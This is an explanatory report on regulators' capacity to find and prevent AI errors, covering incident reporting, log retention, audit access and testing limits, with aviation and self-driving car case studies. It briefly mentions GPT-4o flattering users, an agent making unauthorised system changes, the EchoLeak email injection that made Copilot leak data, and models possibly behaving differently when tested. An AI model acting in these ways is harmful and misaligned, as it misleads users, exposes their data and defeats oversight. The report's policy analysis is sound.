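# Can regulators find and prevent errors in AI systems? Skills, funding, access and incident reporting

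## What a regulator needs in order to find and prevent an AI error

A regulator is a public body with legal power to set rules for an industry and enforce them. Many regulators now oversee products that contain artificial intelligence (AI), such as software that steers cars, reads medical scans or ranks job applicants. When one of these systems fails, the public expects the regulator to notice, find out why and stop the failure from recurring. How well it can do that depends on its regulatory capacity, which is the staff, skills, money, legal powers and information it can use to oversee these systems.

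Errors are harder to find and prevent in AI systems than in most machines. An engineer who takes apart a failed brake can usually point to the part that broke. An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a training process adjusts until the outputs are good enough. Nobody writes the rule that turns an input into an answer, so there is no faulty line to look up. Sometimes even the developer does not know why a model made an error, and a regulator starts with much less information.

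### Errors and where they come from

An AI system error is behaviour that departs from what people meant or allowed the system to do and that causes, or could cause, harm. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, or broke a safety limit that the law or its developer had set. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states, has similar definitions, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) starts from them. The OECD uses "hazard" for anything that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident", which is slightly wider than a near miss because it includes circumstances in which nothing has happened yet.

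The source of an error usually determines who has to fix it. Some errors lie in the model itself. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made it flatter users. OpenAI's best guess was that several changes to training, each of which "had looked beneficial individually", had together caused the problem. Other errors lie in the product built around the model: its standing instructions (the system prompt), the filters, and the code that connects the model to other software. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations, after a change to its system prompt. Fixing a fault like that requires editing the prompt rather than retraining the model.

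The way people use a system can also cause errors. A user may word a request ambiguously, or a business may give the software more access than the task needs. AI agents, which carry out tasks through tools such as a web browser or a bank account, can cause harm even when every component works as designed. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents, points out that an agent "can faithfully execute dangerous instructions from a trusted, authenticated user".

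Agents also take actions that nobody authorised. Ezell and colleagues cite a user who gave an agent remote access to a computer; the agent made unintended changes to the system and left the computer unusable. An investigator could attribute the failure to the model, which chose a bad action, to the product, which allowed it, or to the user, who granted the access. Ezell and colleagues instead treat an incident as the end of a chain of causes. Design and training choices make a system prone to failure, conditions at the time trigger the failure, and the agent then goes wrong at an identifiable point by overlooking an input, misreading it, choosing a bad course of action or carrying out a good one badly.

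### The steps of a diagnosis

EchoLeak was a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read its user's email. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions that made Copilot leak confidential data, without the user clicking on anything. Researchers found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed it, so it was a near miss unless someone else had already exploited it.

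Somebody has to notice an event before a regulator can act on it. An attack that needs no click gives the victim little to notice, so in this case discovery depended on researchers who went looking. A regulator is more likely to learn of incidents if companies have a legal duty to report them, there is a channel for complaints, and enough paid staff read what comes in. Public collections of incidents are a weak substitute. Ezell and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor take their cases from news articles, which rarely contain the prompts and logs that would explain a failure.

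Next, someone must preserve the records. For EchoLeak these would be the malicious email, the intermediate prompts and Copilot's outputs. For an agent that shops or writes code, an investigator also needs the state of each tool before and after the agent used it. Airliners carry flight recorders for this purpose, but an AI company chooses how long to keep its logs unless a law or contract binds it. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements to store nothing by default. A regulator that hears of a failure in the sixth week after it happened may therefore find no records left, and more skill or money won't replace them. To prevent this, it needs a rule that sets a minimum retention period, or the legal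 power to order a company to stop deleting. Keeping logs for longer reduces privacy, because they hold personal information. Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies put redacted logs in the incident report and keep the full ones for investigators who ask.

To reproduce the failure, investigators run the same system on the same inputs and see whether it fails again. They need the exact version of the model, the surrounding code and the settings that control randomness in its output, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt. This takes engineers and computing time. It also takes the company's cooperation, or the power to compel it, because the developer may have replaced the version that failed.

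The hardest step is finding the root cause, the underlying fault that someone must correct to keep the incident from recurring. In the Copilot case, the filters evidently missed both the hidden instructions coming in and the confidential data going out. The public record doesn't show whether the model failed to distinguish the attacker's commands from the user's requests, or distinguished them and complied anyway. These faults need different repairs, and telling them apart requires internal documents and the model's reasoning trace, the text that many models produce while working towards an answer. The trace is imperfect evidence because it does not always match the process that produced the output. This work needs specialists in machine learning, preferably alongside investigators who know how organisations fail. Even full access may not be enough to establish the cause, since OpenAI had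 it in the GPT-4o case and still reached only a hypothesis.

The regulator then has to check who else is exposed. Hundreds of products can use the same model, and a flaw in that model will reach all of them, while a flaw in one company's system prompt will affect only that company's products. This step takes little technical skill, but it requires an up-to-date record of which firms use which models, and somebody has to compile that record before the incident.

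To order a fix, a regulator needs legal authority over the company that can make it, which may be a model developer several contracts away from the firm the regulator normally supervises. The regulator must also be able to specify what the fix should achieve, which is difficult if the previous steps have gone badly.

Last, someone has to verify the fix. A company can train a model to handle the reported example without removing the underlying weakness, so the regulator needs tests that the company has not seen. For EchoLeak, it would also need Microsoft's documentation of the defences before and after the patch. Developers keep changing their products, so a clean result applies only to the version tested. The regulator therefore has to keep monitoring the product after the repair, a practice known in product regulation as post-market surveillance.

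### Kinds of access

Several of these steps amount to an audit, which is a structured examination of a system or its developer against a stated standard by someone other than the system's builders. An audit can include verification, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines as confirming a specific claim, such as how much computing power a company used in training. It can also include evaluation, which means measuring what a system does. How much an auditor can conclude from either depends on what the company lets the auditor see.

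| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | That a failure exists, and how often it occurs on the inputs tried |
| Grey-box | Some internal data, such as the probability the model gives each possible next word | Better estimates of how often a behaviour occurs; some hidden abilities |
| White-box | The parameters and internal computations, with the ability to retrain the model | Failures that ordinary questioning misses; evidence about the mechanism behind a failure |
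| Logs and documents | Records of use, code, training data, change logs, the company's own test results | What happened in a particular case, which decision introduced the fault, and how the company responded to its own findings |

The best-known case for going beyond black-box access comes from Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. At the time, outside auditors of the leading models mostly worked with inputs and outputs alone. Casper and colleagues argued that the range of possible inputs is far too large to cover, so the auditor's choice of questions shapes the result. White-box access lets an auditor compute which small changes to an input will push the model towards failure, where a black-box auditor has to search for them. It also permits a different sort of evidence. Suppose an auditor suspects that a chatbot changes its answers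 to suit a user's politics. Questioning can show that this happens, but a run of clean answers proves little. If no statistical test on the model's internal computations can recover the user's politics, that is better evidence that the chatbot will not adjust to them. (Better, though not conclusive: a cleverer test might recover what the first one missed, and the methods were immature in 2024.)

Casper and colleagues treat access to code, documentation, training data and internal findings as a separate category, which they call "outside-the-box" access. After an incident, this contextual information may well matter more to a regulator than the model's parameters. For example, a change log can show that an error began with a particular update, which testing the finished model cannot show.

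*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for black-box testing because it shows how a system actually behaves, works on any kind of system, and is less likely to leak trade secrets. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and holds that anyone who asks for more should explain why they need it. That seems right. An agency can learn much of what it needs to know about whether a hiring tool rejects women more often than equally qualified men by submitting applications to it. To find out why, or whether the vendor's fix addressed the cause, the agency will usually need more than black-box access.

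*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and the time an evaluator gets. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. According to the paper, evaluators given one to three weeks can often find only the obvious weaknesses, because they don't have time to design new tests or rerun the ones that broke.

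Companies have reasons to limit auditors' access. An outsider can work out details of a model's size and design from its word probabilities alone, and supervising visitors takes staff time. But according to both papers, auditors can work through a controlled interface or on the developer's premises, so that the parameters never leave its servers. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors visit nuclear sites in person. The comparison supports their point about secrecy, though inspection on that scale is expensive.

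### What testing before release can show

Prevention would be simpler if a regulator could demand enough testing before a product goes on sale. A short calculation shows how far that can go. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and testers run *n* independent tests. The chance that they see no failure at all is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%; with any higher rate, a clean run would be less likely still. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so

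*p* ≈ 3/*n*

A thousand tests without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 tests without a failure. If one test fails, they need about 47,000 in total. A rate of 1 in 10,000 is not a demanding standard for a popular product, since a system that handles a million requests a day would fail 100 times a day.

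Software can quickly send a chatbot 30,000 questions, but someone or something has to judge the answers. If a specialist needs five minutes for each, the judging takes 2,500 hours, more than a year of one person's work. Most agencies could not run 30,000 tests on an agent whose every task takes hours and touches live websites. By the same arithmetic, investigators need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of reproducing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs.

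The assumptions are a bigger problem than the cost. Thirty thousand rewordings of the same few questions are not independent tests. The bound also holds only for conditions like those the testers used, and users soon find others. It offers no protection against attackers, who search for an input that works instead of drawing inputs at random, as with EchoLeak. A model may also behave differently when its inputs look like a test, which would make its test results a poor guide to its behavior in use. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception, raised this concern about the low rates of deception it measured in Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. More generally, Casper and colleagues state that without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system. Testing before release can still catch common failures cheaply,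 but rare ones will mostly appear in use, so it is important to notice them there.

### How far agencies fall short

In August 2023 Alex Engler wrote in Brookings' *A comprehensive and distributed approach to AI regulation* that many US federal agencies could not require companies to retain data, code, models and technical documentation, or subpoena that material. They also lacked the technical ability to audit an algorithmic system and the legal authority to set rules for its use. These four capabilities correspond closely to the steps of finding and fixing an error. A regulator can't examine records that a company didn't keep, and it can't order a fix without the authority to set rules. An agency may also lack authority over the company that built the system. Engler's example was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the federal law against discrimination at work but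 could not directly enforce it against a vendor that developed and sold a discriminatory hiring system.

Engler proposed giving agencies administrative subpoenas for algorithms that significantly affect matters already within their remit. Agencies can issue these orders to hand over evidence themselves. The plan would also let agencies write binding rules for the most consequential kinds of system. Engler conceded that it did nothing about staffing. That is a large gap, because an agency that subpoenas a model still needs someone who can examine it.

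Information is just as scarce in finance, a sector with a long tradition of close supervision. The University of Cambridge's researchers asked central banks and other financial authorities about AI in a survey that ran, according to PYMNTS's *Global Watchdogs Struggle to Track Risks From Advanced AI in Finance* (2026), from October 2025 to January 2026. Of about 120 authorities that answered the questions on data, 24% collected data on how widely the industry uses AI, and 43% had no plans to start within two years. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) gives lower figures for the more specific risks:

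| What the authority tracks | Collects data now | No plans within two years |
|---|---|---|
| AI adoption | 24% | 43% |
| Dependence on outside AI suppliers | 18% | 45% |
| Model risk, data quality and governance | 16% | 43% |
| Discrimination, exclusion or systemic bias | 5% | 59% |

The three quarters of authorities without a data collection may still learn about AI at a particular bank through ordinary inspections. But the questions in the table are mostly about where AI is used and who supplies it, which is far from knowing when it fails. The row on suppliers is the most worrying for diagnosing an error. In the same survey, 76% of financial firms used OpenAI's models, so one fault could reach many firms at once, and fewer than one authority in five collected the data that would show which ones. The regulators do seem aware of the problem, since 79% named investment in supervisory tools,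 skills and test environments as a priority.

More money will not close the gap quickly if there are too few AI experts to hire. In EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), twelve national audit offices, from countries including France, Italy, Poland and Israel, compared their governments' readiness for AI. Every country reported a shortage of AI experts. All of them had made some body responsible for oversight, but only about half had published guidelines, and fewer than half had a clearly defined AI budget. These findings cover whole governments, so they show little about any one regulator, except that it must recruit from the same limited pool of experts as the rest of government.

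The US Department of Defense has a Responsible AI Division that reviews the department's own use of AI, which makes it an internal overseer rather than a regulator. In October 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the programme faced workforce and coordination problems at a time when the department counted 378 uses of AI. The division had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post that quotes GAO's findings at length. The council that coordinates the work across the department did not meet from late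 2024 until August 2025.

GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each, a sample too small to generalise from. The Air Force complained that its suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics, even though a military buyer might expect to see more than an outside regulator would.

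## How aviation finds and prevents errors, and where it failed

People who want a public system for AI incidents often take aviation as their model. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) credits shared accident databases with much of the improvement in commercial aviation safety over several decades, and says their success inspired the volunteers who built the AI incident databases. US aviation authorities also have most of the powers that Alex Engler found missing at many other federal agencies. They can make companies keep records and hand them over, they employ engineers who can read those records, and they can ground an aircraft. Yet they failed to prevent the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, and a midair collision near Washington in January 2025, which killed 67. The regulator knew too little about a piece of software before the MAX crashes, and it did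 not use data it already held that showed the danger before the collision.

### Certification, recorders and reports

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes and enforces the safety rules for US civil aviation. It also runs air traffic control, so in that area it oversees itself. Airlines cannot fly a new type of airliner until the FAA certifies that the design meets its rules. Under FAA guidance, the more harm a system's failure could do, the more reliable the system must be. A failure that would probably destroy the aircraft must happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. For a "major" failure, which makes the crew's work noticeably harder but leaves the aircraft controllable, the limit is about once in 100,000 hours.

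Test flights cannot establish the stricter figure. By the 3/*n* rule for failure-free tests, they would have to last three billion hours. Engineers instead calculate the figure from the failure rates of parts. If a sensor gives a false reading once in 100,000 hours, and two sensors fail independently of each other, the chance that both fail in the same hour is

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

which is well inside the limit. This only protects passengers if the sensors really are independent, the system uses both, and the manufacturer has judged the severity of a failure correctly.

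The FAA delegates most of this checking to the manufacturer's own employees, whom it authorises to examine designs and approve them on its behalf. Boeing has had a standing unit for this since 2009. Delegation lets the FAA use engineers who know the aircraft better than an outsider could, and saves it from hiring thousands more. One weakness is that these engineers approve the work of the company that pays their salaries. Delegation can also leave the FAA's own staff so unfamiliar with the design that they no longer know which questions to ask.

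An airliner in service carries a flight data recorder, which stores at least the last 25 hours of speeds, control positions and other measurements, and a second recorder, which stores sound from the cockpit. Operators must immediately tell the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, about any accident and certain serious incidents. They must preserve the wreckage and recordings until investigators take charge. An accident involves death, serious injury or substantial damage. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), which introduced the AI Incident Database, classifies a small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out as an incident, or as an accident if it burns them.

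Most errors are less serious than that, and often only the people who made them know. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which dates from 1976, gives those people a reason to come forward. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others send confidential reports to NASA, the space agency, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names and puts reports in a public database. For its part, the FAA promises not to fine pilots or suspend their licences over an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days and have no violation on record from the previous five years. The promise does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, and the FAA can still record that a violation occurred. (*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which cites ASRS as a precedent for AI, attributes aviation's enforcement immunity to the NTSB in a footnote, but it is the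 FAA that grants this protection.)

Companies need similar reassurance before they share data. In November 2026 Warren Randolph, the NTSB's acting head of aviation safety, told an industry audience that cooperation between government and airlines had depended on keeping the information from being used for enforcement, according to Aviation International News' *NTSB Stresses Importance of Collaboration and Data Use To Boost Safety* (2026).

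The NTSB, which is independent of the FAA, investigates every civil aviation accident in the country, determines the probable cause and recommends changes. It cannot write rules, fine companies or ground aircraft. It also does not decide who is legally to blame, and federal law keeps its conclusions out of lawsuits for damages. Its investigators exclude lawyers and insurers but invite the manufacturer, the airline, the unions and the FAA to contribute technical staff. These staff have a stake in the result, but the NTSB could hardly do the work without them. Congress gave the NTSB about $140 million in fiscal year 2024, when it had roughly 400 employees to cover every mode of transport. The FAA received about $1.7 billion for its aviation safety activities, which employ more than 7,000 people, not counting air traffic controllers.

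### The 737 MAX

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed soon after take-off, killing 157. On both flights a faulty sensor reading had triggered software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly forced the nose down.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them further forward. When the aircraft flew at a steep angle to the oncoming air, the engines tended to lift the nose more than the rules on handling allowed, so Boeing added software called MCAS to compensate. If a sensor on the fuselage showed too steep an angle, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. Pilots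 could reverse the movement with a switch, but five seconds after they released it, MCAS tilted the stabiliser again if the reading was still high. On the Lion Air flight this happened more than 20 times. The pilots' manual did not explain MCAS, so the crew had no way of knowing what was moving the stabiliser.

The code worked as specified, but the specification was wrong because it let a single faulty sensor trigger repeated movements of a large surface at the tail.

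An earlier version of MCAS worked only at high speed, needed a second signal (the force of a sharp manoeuvre) before it acted, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. During flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds, removed the need for the second signal and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as a "major" failure, assuming pilots would recognise it and respond within seconds. That rating put MCAS under the looser reliability limit, so the design could rely on one sensor.

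The FAA staff who decide what pilots must learn about a new aircraft still believed that MCAS worked only at high speed, and agreed to leave it out of the manual. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived them. Delegation was therefore not the only cause, but it made a gap like this easier to miss. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had at first delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and 79 of 91 by November 2016. Just over 40 FAA employees supervised a Boeing unit of about 1,500 people. An international panel of aviation authorities reviewed the certification in 2019 and concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The FAA had the legal power to ask for any document, but its training specialists did not know that MCAS had changed.

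After the Lion Air crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair because it expected pilots to cope with the fault, although the Lion Air crew had just failed to. It told airlines to remind pilots what to do when a stabiliser moves by itself. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, by which time most other countries had already done so. The version of MCAS that it approved in November 2020 compares both sensors, does nothing if they disagree, and acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep.

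Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of any system that can move the flight controls without a command from the pilot, and they face penalties for hiding it. Before the FAA delegates approval of a new and critical design feature, its own staff must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. The FAA also approves the individual employees who act on its behalf, and the act forbids managers to interfere with their work. Large manufacturers must have a safety management system, a formal process for finding hazards and following up on them.

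The act is a sensible answer to the MCAS failure, though it leaves most of the checking with the manufacturer. Concern about the FAA's supervision of Boeing has continued. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because factory workers had not put back the bolts that held it. Senator Maria Cantwell has since blamed years of weak oversight for that accident, both MAX crashes and the Washington collision, according to Transportation Today's *Democratic senators reintroduce legislation strengthening FAA's safety management system*. Cantwell and four colleagues want an outside panel to review the FAA's safety management system.

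### The collision near Washington

On the night of January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. It was the deadliest US aviation accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). The jet was descending to a runway whose approach path crossed a published helicopter route. The helicopter crew had twice told the controller that they could see the jet, but they were probably looking at other lights. They were also flying above the route's maximum altitude and did not know how inaccurate their altimeters could be.

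The investigation took a year and produced 74 findings and 50 recommendations. The final report, the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), starts its statement of probable cause with the FAA, which had put the route too close to the runway approach and then failed to review it or act on the available data. Those data were extensive:

| Record | What it showed near the airport | Who had access |
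|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | 85 close calls with helicopters, February 2020 to October 2024 | Airlines and a data-sharing programme run by the FAA and industry |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | 90 close calls between helicopters and airplanes, March 2013 to March 2024 | The FAA and the sharing programme |
| ASRS | 33 close calls, 1988 to 2024 | The public |
| Collision-warning systems on airliners | 5,328 traffic warnings and 78 instructions to climb, descend or level off, all caused by helicopters, 2021 to 2024 | Airlines and the sharing programme |
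| Radar data on commercial flights | 15,214 events within 1 nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of a helicopter, October 2021 to December 2024 | The FAA and the sharing programme |
| A separate FAA radar analysis | 348 encounters within 500 feet on two helicopter routes, January 2018 to February 2025 | The FAA's air traffic organisation |

Transportation Today and others described the 15,214 events as near misses, which overstates them. Pilots who can see each other may legally fly closer than a mile, and the data do not show which events were of this kind. The aircraft came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically in only 85 of the events, though that is still about two a month at one airport.

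Voluntary reporting seems to have worked better than the outcome suggests. Pilots filed about 18 reports a year, close to the number of times a helicopter triggered an instruction to climb, descend or level off. These may not be the same events, but pilots were evidently reporting serious incidents. Their reports also described the right problems, including helicopters flying too high, one controller doing two jobs, and close calls on approach to the runway where the jet was about to land. Such reports cannot show how often aircraft come close without anyone noticing. Somebody had to analyse the radar data to find that out.

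The FAA's air traffic organisation could see nearly all of these records and did not identify the risk. One of its systems, which detects risky encounters automatically, flagged 874 near the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers classified none of them as a near collision, because they looked mostly for broken rules and relied on their own judgement, with no agreed standard for how close was too close. The FAA also had not used its radar data to check whether helicopters kept to their altitude limits. When analysts did so after the accident, they found that 260 of the 523 flights on that stretch of the route in the previous 13 months had exceeded the limit at least once.

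Some of this is easier to see in hindsight. Instructions to climb, descend or level off were less common near Reagan National than nationally (13.9 against 21.7 per 10,000 flights), and the airport ranked 114th of 257. An analyst using that standard measure would have looked elsewhere first. But the warning system does not issue those instructions close to the ground, so the measure was least useful for detecting the danger there, which came from helicopters passing under landing jets.

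Before the collision, staff at the airport's control tower had used incident reports to identify danger spots, including the place where the aircraft later collided, and had proposed changes to the helicopter charts. Managers higher up in the air traffic organisation resisted, and the fact that risks are clearer in hindsight does not excuse that response. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026), a presentation to the board, reported that staff in that organisation feared retaliation for raising safety issues. An external scheme like ASRS can protect people from FAA penalties, but it can't make their own managers listen to them.

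Other organisations had too little information to act. Helicopter operators often did not know that they had set off alarms in airliners, and one changed its procedures as soon as it found out. The Army had no reports of near misses around the airport. Defense Department policy required it to collect flight data from its helicopters for safety purposes, but the programme had no funding, so the Army did not collect the data.

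The FAA restricted the airspace immediately after the collision and removed that section of the route from its charts on March 14, 2025. To reveal the next such pattern sooner, NTSB (2026) recommended that the FAA define a close encounter objectively, publish a database of these encounters, and promptly notify everyone involved in one. It also recommended that the Army start monitoring its helicopters' flight data.

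The FAA can decline these recommendations, and has done so before. After a 2019 collision between sightseeing aircraft in Alaska, the NTSB asked the FAA to require some operators to carry equipment that receives other aircraft's broadcast positions and warns the pilots. The FAA replied in November 2024, two months before the Washington collision, that its existing requirements were adequate. In the NTSB's simulation of the Washington collision, such equipment would have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before impact. When a bill in the House of Representatives left out a general requirement for this equipment, the NTSB publicly refused to support the bill (NTSB, 2026). It accepted a revised text a month later (*Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board*, 2026). The NTSB's influence depends on publishing its evidence and on Congress paying attention.

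### What carries over to AI

Separating the investigator from the regulator would be useful for AI, and several proposals for an AI review board copy this arrangement. The NTSB could name the FAA's own decisions as a cause of the collision because it had taken no part in them. An agency that had approved an AI system would be badly placed to investigate its failure, and a developer would be even worse placed. Yet under the EU's AI Act, developers investigate their own incidents, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the act does not specifically require providers of AI systems to report what they find.

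The law article *Incident reporting and investigation under the AI Act* (Chatzipanagiotis, 2026) uses aviation to argue that the EU should separate incident reporting from liability and add independent investigators. The EU has taken some steps in that direction. Its nearest equivalent to preserving wreckage is a rule that a provider must not alter a system in a way that could hide the cause of an incident before informing the authorities, according to the law firm Freshfields' commentary *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). Another firm's guide, act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, says the European Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. This assurance is weaker than the one the FAA gives pilots, because a regulator could still fine a company for the breach its report revealed.

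Victims need evidence to win compensation, and the threat of lawsuits makes companies careful, so this separation could do harm if it kept evidence from victims. Aviation handles this risk fairly well. Courts cannot use the NTSB's conclusions in a damages case, but the NTSB publishes the facts it collects (more than 19,000 pages for the Washington collision), and families can still sue.

The protection for individuals would be harder to copy. The FAA can offer pilots leniency because it issues their licences and can suspend them. AI engineers have no such licence and are more likely to fear being dismissed, or sued by their employer for breaching confidentiality, so they would need legal protection as whistleblowers.

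Logs can serve as flight recorders for AI systems if someone keeps them. Ansari reports that Google's cloud platform stores prompts and responses for 60 days for certain advanced models, including some of Anthropic's, regardless of the developer's own retention policy. A model downloaded and run on a private computer may leave no log that an investigator can reach. Unlike aviation investigators, AI investigators can sometimes rerun the failure. The NTSB had to reconstruct the collision from recordings, radar and simulation.

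The structure of the AI industry is less favourable. Boeing and Airbus build most of the world's large airliners, and pilots fly them under common rules. A few companies also build the most capable AI models, but thousands of others turn those models into products for hospitals, banks and schools. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* pointed out in 2020 that AI can fail in any setting, while aviation accidents share a well-defined one. The paper also drew on the public catalogue of software security flaws, which had 141,076 entries at the time and gives each flaw an identifier that every industry can use. This catalogue may be a better precedent than aviation for faults in a model that many products share, but it only records flaws, and somebody else has to investigate them.

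AI products also change much faster than aircraft. Boeing applied to certify the MAX in 2012, received approval in 2017, and expected airlines to fly it for decades. A year-long investigation is worthwhile when thousands of similar flights will follow. An AI developer may have replaced a model before such an investigation ends, so investigators would need to publish early findings and focus on causes that can carry over to later versions, such as a training method or a missing safeguard.

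The biggest difference is in the standards. Aviation can set a limit of one failure in a billion hours because engineers know how often parts fail and can add independent backups. An AI model has no parts with known failure rates. A second model that checks the first may have learned from similar data and make the same mistake, so nobody can multiply the two probabilities as engineers do for separate sensors. Regulators could start by defining near misses, as the NTSB now wants the FAA to do for aircraft. For AI agents, developers could automatically record how often a safeguard blocks an action that the user had not authorised, and regulators could compare the figures across products without waiting for anyone to get hurt.

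## Self-driving cars and the US road safety agency

Carmakers in the United States do not need government approval for a new vehicle, even one that drives itself, whereas aircraft makers need the FAA to approve a new airliner. The carmaker certifies that the vehicle meets federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets those standards, looks for problems once the vehicle is on the road, so it needs to hear about failures quickly. Since 2021 it has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving, and some of those reports have helped it find faulty software. But companies can leave the most important fact out of a report, and they do not have to report dangerous driving unless it leads to a crash.

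### Self-certification and recalls

The federal standards deal mostly with equipment, such as brakes, mirrors, seat belts and airbags. None tests whether a car's software drives well. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed allowing driverless cars without a brake pedal. It kept the required stopping distances but said that whether the software brakes at the right moment is "an independent question", according to a survey by the law firm Covington, *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026).

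Most driverless cars so far have kept a steering wheel and pedals, because many of the standards assume a human driver. A manufacturer that wants to leave out these controls can ask for an exemption for up to 2,500 vehicles a year. By June 2026, NHTSA had granted one such exemption and was considering another, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026).

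NHTSA therefore polices software mainly through its power to act on defects. Manufacturers must recall any vehicle or equipment with a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, and the law treats driving software as equipment. When NHTSA suspects a defect, it opens a preliminary evaluation, which it may follow with a more detailed engineering analysis. It can order a recall if the company refuses to start one. Investigations generally take 4 to 18 months.

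Robotaxi companies usually carry out a recall by sending the cars a software update. A company that owns its whole fleet can finish the repair before it files the paperwork. If NHTSA doubts that the repair worked, it can open a recall query.

### The crash-reporting order

NHTSA created the reporting duty by using its existing power to demand information, which was much faster than writing a new safety standard. It served the Standing General Order on 108 companies in June 2021, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The companies included carmakers, ride-hailing firms and software developers.

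The order covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system, such as the one in a Waymo robotaxi, does all the driving, at least in certain conditions. A Level 2 driver-assistance system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road. A company must report certain crashes on public roads if its system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact.

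NHTSA's current order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), defines a crash broadly. If a robotaxi brakes for no reason and two cars behind it collide, that counts as a crash even if nothing touches the robotaxi. The company's duty to report begins when it hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not confirmed the facts.

The shortest deadline applies to severe crashes. These are crashes in which someone dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or an airbag goes off. For automated driving systems, a crash also counts as severe if a vehicle has to be towed. The 2025 amendment relaxed several duties:

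| Duty | Before June 16, 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| First report of a severe crash | Within one day of hearing about it | Within five days |
| Follow-up | On the tenth day, then monthly if the company learns anything material | Monthly, and only for new information on nine listed items |
| Driver-assistance crash with no result worse than a towed vehicle | Report required | No report |
| Minor crash involving an automated driving system | Monthly report for any damage | Monthly report if damage is likely to exceed $1,000, or if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved |

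The agency loses little information from the new threshold for minor crashes, which mostly exempts companies from reporting that another driver bumped into a robotaxi. It loses more by no longer requiring a report when a vehicle is towed, because a crash can leave a car undrivable without setting off an airbag, and millions of cars have driver assistance.

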